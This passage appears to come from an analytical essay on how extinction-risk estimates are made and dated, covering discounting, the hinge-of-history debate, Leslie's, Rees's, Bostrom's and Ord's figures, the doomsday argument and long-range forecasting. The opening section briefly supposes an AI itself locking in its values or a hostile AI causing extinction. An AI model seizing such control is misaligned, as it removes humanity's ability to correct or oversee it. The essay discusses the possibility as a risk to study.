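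### Control by advanced AI

Bostrom suggested in 2014 that advanced AI might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single power that could manage every later danger. Thorstad does not assess this, because he thinks it raises too many questions for one paper. The omission is large because, of the four reasons for expecting the risk to fall, this is the one that could most plausibly bring a thousandfold reduction within a century or two.

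MacAskill calls a closely related idea value lock-in. Whoever held power when the technology arrived, whether people or the AI itself, could keep their values in force indefinitely, and the rest of history would then depend on one short period.

The event that ended the perils could also be the catastrophe. A hostile AI might cause extinction, and a permanent tyranny might reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing while losing most of humanity's potential. The calculations above assume that each safe century is worth as much as one today. If centuries under such a tyranny were worth only a tenth as much, the gains from reaching safety would be about a tenth as large.

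Moving the end of the perils from 2045 to 2450 would only halve the value of reducing the risk now. In the 2023 study of disagreement about AI, those were the concerned group's and the sceptics' median dates for AI becoming the main force shaping the future. If AI ended the perils on those dates, they would last one century or about five. With the other numbers in Thorstad's formula unchanged, the gain from reducing this century's risk would be 1,670 × f × v in the first case and about 800 × f × v in the second. The two groups differ far more in their estimates of the risk itself, which the sceptics put much lower.

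### Discounting later losses

Governments that discount the future heavily have little reason to consider the risk in later centuries. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a loss 100 years from now counts for 5% of its full value, and a loss 200 years from now counts for 0.3%. If the chance of extinction is one in six in every century, and extinction would be an equally large loss whenever it happened, about 96% of the discounted loss falls within the first hundred years.

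Economists discount future benefits for several reasons. People in the future may be richer, so an extra dollar would do them less good. Some economists also give less weight to later benefits simply because they are later, which many philosophers find hard to justify. And a benefit may never arrive, for instance because nobody is alive to enjoy it.

The economist Nicholas Stern used the last of these reasons in his 2007 review of climate change. He discounted future people's welfare only for the chance that they would never exist, and he put the annual probability of extinction at 0.1%. The table shows how much of a loss remains after discounting at his rate, at the conventional 3%, and at a tenth of his rate.

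| Years until the loss | Discounted at 3% a year | At Stern's 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 90% | 99% |
| 200 | 0.3% | 82% | 98% |
| 500 | Less than 0.0001% | 61% | 95% |

Under Stern's rate, the third century from now matters nearly as much as this one. But even a small annual risk adds up over very long periods, and a loss a thousand years from now counts for only 37% as much as the same loss today. Thorstad therefore thinks people who want to give the distant future less weight may not need to value it less for its own sake. If they believe extinction risk is high and will stay high, that belief already justifies much of the reduction.

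*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that the annual risk may be far below Stern's figure of 0.1%. It cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks Stern exaggerated the risk at least tenfold. Humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years is only about 0.005% if the annual risk is 0.1%, but 37% if it is 0.01%. If the two rates seem equally credible, the average chance of survival is about 18%, the same as under a constant risk of 0.017% a year. That is much closer to the lower rate, so uncertainty about the rate makes a long future more likely than the midpoint of the two rates would suggest.

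### Acting now or leaving it to later generations

People who do not discount the future at all may still want to leave later dangers to later generations. MacAskill points out that money invested at 5% a year above inflation would grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If the return exceeded world economic growth by one percentage point, the investment's share of the world economy would grow sevenfold over that time. Later people would probably also know more. In his example, we have a 60% chance of choosing the best use of some resources, and our successors have an 80% chance. If the right choice is worth 1, we should be willing to give up to 0.2 to let them decide.

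Knowledge greatly affects how well people can respond to a risk. A well-educated European in 1600, for example, did not know about the danger from asteroids or supervolcanoes and could have done nothing about it. MacAskill thinks this person would have done better to pass resources on to us, and we may be in the same position compared with people in 2400.

MacAskill defines the influence of a time as the expected good that someone could do by spending a given amount of resources directly at that time, based on what they know. The strongest form of the "hinge of history" claim is that people today are among the most influential who will ever live. If 100 trillion people are still to come, the chance that a randomly chosen person is among the million most influential is one in 100 million. Raising this to one in ten would take evidence that favours the claim by a factor of about 10 million.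 MacAskill compares this with a typical positive result from a randomised trial, which favours its hypothesis by a factor of about three. The arguments for a time of perils are informal, and people who want more action against extinction have a motive to overrate them. He concludes that this century may be unusually influential but is unlikely to be the most influential of all.

*The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (Mogensen, 2022) criticises the argument from probability and the argument from growing knowledge, and finds MacAskill's definition of influence ambiguous. One problem with starting from a random draw is that we already know several unusual facts about our position. We live early in history, on a single planet, during rapid growth. MacAskill takes these facts seriously but thinks they apply about as well to any time in the next few centuries as to today. If he is right, they support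 Parfit's claim about the next few centuries better than the claim that we must act in this century.

Nobody can spend the fund if humanity dies out first. At a risk of one in six per century, the chance of that happening within the 200 years is 31%. That expected loss is small compared with 17,000-fold growth, so the argument for investing still holds for dangers in 2300. It does not hold for a danger such as a war in 2060, because the money would not be spent until 2226.

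Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 5% chance of causing extinction in the next 30 years, and an unknown technology has a 5% chance of doing so in the decades after 2300. Both add about the same amount to a three-century estimate. But only people alive in the next 30 years can stop the pathogen, while people in 2280 will probably have a much better idea of what the unknown technology is and how to control it. Extending the period an estimate covers can therefore make the total risk much larger without giving the present generation much more to do.

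Some later dangers still call for early action because future generations could not undo the choices that caused them. If a government used advanced AI to make its rule permanent in 2060, people in 2300 might understand the mistake but be unable to correct it.

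## How published estimates justify their dates

Whether an estimate of the danger should cover one century or five depends partly on the evidence behind it. Five estimates recur in writing about human extinction. John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph, gave one for the next five centuries in his book *The End of the World* and explained his reasoning in a newspaper article, *The end is nigh* (1996). Bostrom gave another in his 2002 paper, Martin Rees a third in his book *Our Final Century* (2003), and Ord a fourth, one in six, in 2020. The fifth comes from a survey of people at an Oxford conference, which Sandberg and Bostrom reported in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008).

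| Estimate | Outcome | Period | Probability | Rate per century, if constant | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, article | Extinction | Five centuries | 40% | 9.7% | A guess of 5% from known dangers, raised by the doomsday argument |
| Leslie, book | Extinction | Five centuries | 30% or more | 6.9% or more | The same dangers and argument |
| Bostrom, 2002 | Existential catastrophe | None given | 25% or more | Cannot be calculated | Personal judgement after weighing several kinds of argument |
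| Rees, 2003 | End of present civilisation | To 2100 | 50% or more | 51% or more | A review of threats, mostly from new technology |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Extinction | Before 2100 | 19% (median) | 20% | Best guesses of conference participants |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | Next 100 years | One in six | 17% | Personal judgements about separate risks |

### What Leslie and Rees actually claimed

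Leslie was more hopeful in his book than in his article. He was inclined to put humanity's chance of surviving five centuries at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent", which leaves a risk of at least 30%. The engineer Ronald Bracewell quoted this estimate in *Apocalypse sooner or later*, a 1996 review for Times Higher Education.

If the risk is constant, that works out to about 6.9% a century, since 0.931 to the fifth power is about 0.7. A 2021 version of the encyclopedia article *Global catastrophic risk* wrongly gives about 9%, which would compound to about 38% over five centuries. The 6.9% figure is not Leslie's estimate for the twenty-first century, because he did not expect the danger to be constant. He thought, for example, that a disaster with self-replicating nanomachines was probably two or three centuries away.

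People have misreported Rees more seriously. In *A darker future for our pale blue dot* (2003), a review of Rees's book, the former diplomat Crispin Tickell reports that Rees gave "our present civilisation" no better than an even chance of lasting until 2100. People could outlive that civilisation. But the publisher gave the book a subtitle about a 50/50 threat to "Humanity's Survival", and *The Economist* later reported that Rees had put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at around 50%. CSER, the Cambridge research centre that Rees co-founded, reproduced the passage on its website in *The Economist: Will humans wipe out humanity?* (2019). The journalist Sean Illing correctly applied the even odds to civilisation in an article for Vox, excerpted in *Vox interviews Martin Rees* (2018).

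Rees's later remarks leave little doubt that his estimate refers to lesser catastrophe rather than extinction. When an interviewer asked him for the basis of his figure, in Hulme's *X-Risks and Human Destiny* (2017), he replied that "we can't really calculate it", but said there was at least a 50% risk of a very severe setback to civilisation by 2100. In the same year he told the Cambridge science magazine BlueSci (2017) that it was "most unlikely anything could happen that would wipe out all humanity". Citing his estimate as evidence for extinction therefore contradicts his view.

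Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25%, but he set no date. Ord's one in six already allows for people taking the risks more seriously in future, according to a note in *xrisk questions*, a collection of forecasts.

### When dangerous technology is expected to arrive

Most of these writers expect the danger to come from inventions, so they choose a period long enough for those inventions to arrive. Rees made this case in *A planet on the brink of oblivion* (2003). In the twentieth century only a handful of people controlled weapons that could destroy civilisation, but he feared that biotechnology and computing might eventually give ordinary citizens similar power. If millions of people had that power, one irrational act or mistake would be enough to destroy civilisation. However, he suspected that the world would never reach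 that point, because smaller attacks would come first. People would know that nobody could prevent the next one, so society might decay before anyone had the means to end it. His argument again supports a forecast of collapse better than one of extinction.

This kind of argument depends on predicting which technologies will arrive and when, and the record so far is discouraging. In 2002, Bostrom ranked the misuse of nanotechnology as the most likely cause of sudden extinction. Six years later, participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's survey gave nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent AI each a median 5% chance of causing extinction by 2100. They thought nanotechnology weapons were twice as likely as AI to kill at least a billion people (10% against 5%). Yet in 2025 ÓhÉigeartaigh still listed this kind of nanotechnology among things that nobody has developed, and AI accounts for more than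 half of Ord's total.

Some of Leslie's evidence also turned out to be wrong. Part of his case for environmental collapse was that the world's population was doubling every 35 years. At that rate, it would have grown from 5.7 billion in 1996 to more than 10 billion by now, but it is a little over 8 billion. Bracewell's review gave a growth rate of 1.4% a year, which already implied a doubling time of about 50 years.

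Expectations about AI have moved the other way. Leslie reported in 1996 that people working on AI often expected computers to overtake humans during the coming century. By 2025, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh, a rapidly growing number of research leaders thought AI with general, human-level abilities was feasible within decades or even years. In December 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years at 10–20%. By 2026, a writer worried mainly about AI had little reason to use a period of five centuries, because most of the danger would fall near the start of it.

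Expecting a technology sooner can raise an estimate of the risk this century, even if nobody has learned anything new about how dangerous it is. Suppose that advanced AI carries a one-off 10% risk of extinction when it arrives. The risk within a century is 3.3% if AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 300 years, but 10% if it is certain to arrive within 30 years. The risk over five centuries is 10% in both cases. So when somebody's estimate for 2100 goes up, it could be because they have become more worried about AI or only because they expect it sooner. The estimate should fall if the technology arrives and nothing terrible happens.

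Even with shorter timelines, not everyone thinks extinction is likely. In August 2026, users of the forecasting website Metaculus put the probability of extinction by 2100 at about 2%.

Cremer and Kemp object to the whole approach, accusing the field of technological determinism, the assumption that dangerous inventions will arrive whatever people decide. The criticism seems fair for any estimate that treats the arrival date as fixed, since governments can ban research or decline to fund it. It is less fair to Ord, whose figure includes some allowance for how people will respond.

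### Humanity's record of survival

For natural dangers there is better evidence, because humanity has lived with asteroids and volcanoes for a very long time. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used this in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019). If the chance of extinction is μ in every year, the chance of surviving for T years is

(1 − μ)^T, or approximately e^(−μT).

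*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the natural risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000 a year, our species would have had less than a one in a million chance of lasting this long, so we can be almost certain that the risk is lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be about 10%, so we can be less confident that the risk is below that level. The genus *Homo* is about 2 million years old, and the same 10% standard gives a limit of 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly one in 9,000 a century.

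Bostrom warned in 2002 that past survival might be poor evidence of resilience. Nobody is alive to observe a planet on which people have died out, so we were bound to find that our own ancestors had survived. Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues concluded that this problem probably makes little difference to their limits. They also found their results consistent with how long other mammals and early human species have lasted. ÓhÉigeartaigh credits the risk analyst Seth Baum with a different concern, that modern civilisation has weaknesses early humans did not have. A volcanic winter that scattered bands of hunters survived might do more damage to people who depend on global trade.

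The method is of almost no use for new technology because T is so short. As with the rule of three that some tournament forecasters applied to nuclear war, a record of about eighty years rules out very little. Leslie, Rees and Ord could all be far too pessimistic or far too optimistic about nuclear war without contradicting that record. For a pathogen or machine that nobody has built yet, T is zero, so the formula sets no limit on the risk. The formula also assumes that the risk is constant, which people who worry about new inventions deny.

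So the survival record supports the widespread view that natural causes contribute very little to the danger this century. It doesn't show how much technology contributes, or when.

### The doomsday argument

Leslie raised his estimate from 5% to 40% because of the doomsday argument, not because he had learned of a new danger. The cosmologist Brandon Carter devised the argument in the early 1980s. It starts from our place in the order of human births. If humanity dies out soon, roughly one in ten of all the people who ever live will have been alive at the same time as us. If it lasts for many more centuries or spreads through the galaxy, the proportion might be one in 10,000 or much less. Leslie thinks we should be reluctant to believe that our position is so exceptional, so he treats it as evidence for early extinction.

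The size of the shift follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence. A risk of 5% means odds of 5 to 95. Multiplying those odds by the ratio of the two proportions, 1,000 in this example, gives odds of about 53 to 1, or a risk of 98%. Leslie raised the risk only to 40%, which corresponds to a factor of about 13. He stopped there partly because he thought the argument is weaker if the number of future people is not yet settled. That may be sensible, but it means he did not calculate the 40%.

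The astrophysicist Richard Gott reached a similar idea independently and published it in 1993. His version uses time instead of births, and it doesn't need an initial guess about the danger:

1. Let r be the fraction of humanity's total lifespan that has already passed. If there is nothing special about the present, r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.
2. There is then a 95% chance that r lies between 0.025 and 0.975.
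3. If r is 0.975, the future is 1/39 as long as the past. If r is 0.025, it is 39 times as long.
4. With a past of 200,000 years, humanity will last between about 5,100 and 7.8 million more years, with 95% confidence.

Gott's rule also gives a probability for any shorter period. If the past has length t, the chance that the end comes within a further period Y is Y/(t + Y). The answer depends greatly on whether we measure the past in years or in births. The second row of the table is based on Leslie's figure of 60 billion births so far and an assumed future rate of about 130 million births a year.

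| What is counted | Extinction within one century | Extinction within five centuries |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 0.05% | 0.25% |
| Births | 18% | 52% |

Someone who wanted to frighten people could count births, and someone who wanted to reassure them could count years. Neither choice is obviously wrong.

This is part of the main objection, that we have no good reason to treat ourselves as a random sample of all the people or years in human history. The physicist Carlton Caves illustrates the problem by imagining that you walk into a party and learn that a woman is celebrating her 50th birthday. By Gott's rule, there is a 95% chance that she will live for between 1.3 and 1,950 more years, and a one in three chance that she will reach 150. Nobody would believe that, because we know a lot about how long people live. A defender can say that the rule applies only where we know nothing else, but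 we do know other things about humanity's prospects. Gott's rule would have given almost the same answer in 1900 as today, although nuclear weapons did not exist in 1900.

A second reply, first made by the philosopher of physics Dennis Dieks, removes the effect entirely. If a thousand times as many people will live in one possible future as in another, you were a thousand times as likely to exist in the larger one. That exactly cancels the factor of 1,000 in Leslie's example, and the risk returns to 5%. But this reasoning favours any theory that includes more people, however little other evidence there is for it, and many philosophers find that hard to accept. In 2002, Bostrom thought the doomsday argument might be sound in theory but that our actual situation does not meet some of its conditions, so he did not use it for his own estimate.

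He gave slightly more weight to another argument that avoids guesses about particular inventions. We see no sign of other civilisations spreading through space, so some step between a lifeless planet and a spacefaring society must be extremely improbable. If that step is still ahead of us, perhaps nearly every civilisation destroys itself. But it could equally be behind us, in the origin of life or of complex cells. Bostrom concluded that we can infer little from the lack of signs at present, though finding traces of independent life elsewhere would be bad news because it would suggest that the early steps are easy. Even then, we would not know whether the danger was in this century or a thousand years away.

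### Extrapolating from smaller disasters

Insurers estimate the chance of a very large flood by studying many smaller ones. The economist Robin Hanson applied the same idea to extinction in his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). For several kinds of disaster, including wars and earthquakes, the number of deaths roughly follows a power law, in which the chance of an event falls by a fixed proportion each time the death toll doubles. If the chance falls slowly enough, a few enormous events account for most of the expected deaths.

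Small changes to the curve greatly change the estimated frequency of the largest disasters. Suppose that a disaster killing at least 1% of humanity happens about once a century, and that a disaster at least s times as large is 1/s^α times as frequent. Extinction corresponds to s = 100, so its chance per century is about 10% if α is 0.5, about 1% if α is 1, and 0.01% if α is 2. These three curves are invented, but choosing between them would take a great deal of data about very large disasters, and there have been very few.

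The forum post *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* extrapolates from real figures for deaths in conflicts. It fits 111 types of curve to the worst tenth of the years on record, in which conflict killed between 0.175% and 0.63% of humanity. Extinction would be about 160 times as deadly as the worst of those years, so the curves have to extend far beyond the data. The post also corrects for missing deaths in older records by guessing that they were 10% complete in 1700 and 90% complete in 1900. Its full title includes the answer, "Yet again, not on priors", meaning that the history of conflict alone gives no good reason to expect a war to cause extinction. That may well be right for wars like those of the past, but a war fought with engineered pathogens might not follow the same curve.

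A simple power law also gives implausible results for extinction, the outcome that matters most here. With α at 0.5, about 99.5% of disasters that killed at least 99% of people would kill everyone. That contradicts most of what we know about how hard it would be to reach the last scattered survivors. Any reasonable curve has to bend as the death toll approaches the whole population, and no past disaster shows how sharply. Extrapolation can be useful for studying catastrophes that kill 5% or 10% of humanity, but we can't use it to estimate how often they would lead to extinction.

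### Why so many estimates stop at 2100

The date is often a convention. Rees in 2003, Sandberg and Bostrom in 2008, and the organisers of the forecasting tournament in 2022 all used the end of the century, so their periods last roughly 97, 92 and 78 years respectively. Ord used a hundred years, which run to about 2120.

A round date makes forecasts easier to compare, and 2100 is close enough that many children alive today will see it. But no technology is expected in that particular year, and the danger doesn't change when the year ends. Leslie's 500 years is just as round, but it is long enough to include the nanotechnology disaster that he expected to be centuries away, which an estimate for 2100 would mostly exclude.

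A fixed date also makes estimates go out of date even if nobody changes their mind. If the conference participants' 19% reflected a constant hazard rate, the remaining risk from 2026 to 2100 is about 16%. A writer who still quotes 19% for that period is, strictly speaking, implying that the danger has grown.

### How much the figures are worth

Ord's one in six estimate expresses how strongly he believes extinction will happen, after studying the subject. We can check a weather forecaster's one in six chance of rain by counting how often it rained after similar forecasts, but we can't check Ord's estimate this way because extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to check it. His estimate can still be valuable if his beliefs rest on more than other people's guesses.

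Often they do not. In the forum discussion *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, one writer explains why they tell people that the risk of extinction by 2100 is about 10%, or between 5% and 19%. They list four sources:

- the 2008 conference survey, which gives 19%;
- Stern's review of climate change, whose assumed risk of 0.1% a year comes to 9.5% over a century;
- a Vox article that cites the survey and gives a range of 5% to 19%, though the writer can't tell where the 5% comes from;
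- a 2016 report that refers to the first two sources again.

The apparent agreement between four sources rests on an informal poll and a number that Stern needed for his discount rate. Bostrom himself later cautioned that the people polled might not represent experts more widely. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that Ord's estimate is similar to the survey's, but adds that both are subjective. The two estimates are also of different outcomes, so their similarity is weaker support than it seems.

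In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed ten ways of estimating these risks. They found that researchers often keep citing figures from poorly executed studies when more rigorous ones exist. They wanted researchers to make more use of structured ways of questioning experts, though they did not recommend one method for everything. One such way of questioning experts is the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates anonymously, see a summary of the others' answers, and then revise their own. This would be a clear improvement on handing out a form at a conference. As the tournament showed, though, a careful procedure doesn't guarantee agreement or reliable answers.

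Even simple arithmetic would improve some estimates. Bracewell complained that Leslie discussed each danger at length and then merely said what he felt inclined to believe about the total. Leslie's excuse was that the total could not exceed 100%, but this is a problem only if one adds the risks. Five independent risks of 30% each add up to 150%, while the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. Times Higher Education's reviewer was right that actuaries do this routinely, though the result would be only as accurate as the five guesses.

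According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, Thorstad has argued that Ord's guesses are too high for both climate change and engineered pandemics. But even if the risk from engineered pandemics, which Ord puts at one in thirty, were zero, Ord's total would fall only from 16.7% to about 13.8%, assuming the risks are independent. Removing the one in ten for AI instead would cut it to about 7.4%. The total therefore depends mainly on a single judgement about a technology with no historical record, and critics who want to show that the total is badly wrong have to address that judgement.

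Ord says his figures are meant only to show the right order of magnitude. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* questions whether we can know even that much, except perhaps for dangers such as asteroids, for which there are data and established models. This seems right to me, because nothing in the survival record or the history of smaller disasters would rule out a total risk ten times lower than Ord's.

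It would not rule out a higher one either. Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that people may judge a scenario plausible because it resembles films and novels, in which humans usually fight back and win. Sudden extinction makes a poor story, so people may take it less seriously than they should.

Forecasts for 2100 would be easier to trust if forecasts from several decades ago had turned out well. Luke Muehlhauser looked for such a record in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), a review for Open Philanthropy of forecasts made ten or more years ahead. Most old forecasts were too vague to score and came without probabilities, and it was often unclear whether the forecasters had tried hard to be accurate. He concluded that the evidence is too thin to show how well people can make long-range forecasts, not that such forecasting is impossible.

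Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2023) had better evidence, the probabilities that experts gave in 1988 and 1997 for events over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. The forecasts concerned the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also fell faster with time. This is mildly encouraging for people who study particular dangers, since expertise can evidently help over decades on some questions. But Tetlock and his colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, and forecasters could look back at earlier cases of both. Human extinction has no earlier cases, and AI is changing quickly. Ord's estimate also covers a period four times as long as the longest of those forecasts, and Leslie's covers one twenty times as long.
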